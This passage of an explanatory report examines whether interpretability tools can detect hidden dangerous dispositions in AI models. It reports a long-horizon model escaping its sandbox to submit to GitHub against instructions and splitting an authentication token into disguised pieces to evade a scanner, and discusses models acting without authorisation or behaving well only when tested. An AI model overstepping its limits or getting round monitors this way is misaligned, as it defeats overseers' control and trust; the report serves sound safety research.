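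The latents explain only a small part of the model's behaviour. Their natural activation strength predicted misconduct only slightly better than chance on 1,000 answers to 100 test prompts. No latents for deception or secrecy stood out in the comparison, but Anthropic cautions that its experiments were "far from airtight". A latent that did not activate on any of the test sets could not have appeared in the rankings.

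Anthropic used unsupervised model diffing again in its assessment of Claude Opus 4.5.

### Unwanted actions on long tasks

In 2026, a disposition that nobody had planted appeared in a new kind of deployment. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built to work on its own for very long periods took unwanted actions during limited internal use. OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed these actions.

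In one case, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, but a benchmark's instructions called for a submission on GitHub. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to block outside access, and then made the submission. Earlier models had given up at this point. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using an authentication token, so the model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran.

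OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the incidents and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity.

The post cites reasoning in which the model openly described getting around the scanner, but it reports no analysis of the model's activations. It therefore offers no evidence on whether the relevant features were dormant before deployment or already active on shorter tasks.

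Anthropic's models show that internal analysis can be informative once such behaviour has appeared. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active in earlier versions of Mythos during unauthorised actions. Anthropic reports that the later Mythos 5 still sometimes acts recklessly to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal activity represents these actions as transgressive.

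### Whether a dangerous disposition could stay silent

One reason for optimism is that training is unlikely to build an elaborate mechanism it never uses. The gradient for a ReLU neuron's weights is zero when the neuron is off, so a neuron that stayed off throughout training would learn nothing. Any complicated disposition must therefore consist largely of parts that were active at some point during training. A developer can add text from every stage of its own training to the dictionary's data, whereas the poisoned examples behind a planted backdoor may be missing because the attacker withheld them. Anthropic has already monitored Claude Mythos Preview's internal activity on reinforcement-learning transcripts on a large scale.

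A disposition that affects many situations should be visible in ordinary conversations. The *AuditBench* agent identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs using only chat.

But the parts can be active in training without the dangerous behaviour appearing. Suppose a model has learned to try another approach whenever something blocks it, and one attempt in 1,000 breaks a rule. The chance of a violation is 0.5% on a task with five obstacles and 63% on a task with 1,000. A dictionary could contain a correctly labelled latent for trying another approach, and the auditor would still have no reason to worry until someone ran very long tasks.

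A model that behaved well only to avoid being caught would be harder still to expose. *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card and Alignment* includes the objection that such a model would usually misbehave only very rarely, so good behaviour in tests is weak evidence that a model is not of this kind. The objection depends on a degree of strategic planning that Anthropic found no sign of in Sonnet 4.5.

The steering results suggest a simpler way for a disposition to go undetected in every test. If every test activates the latent for fake content, and the model's caution partly depends on that latent, the model may first act without it in real use. This can happen without any dormant feature firing, because a familiar latent only has to stop firing, and a monitor that looks for new latents would miss it. An auditor can test for this before release by suppressing the latent, but only if they have guessed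 which latent matters.
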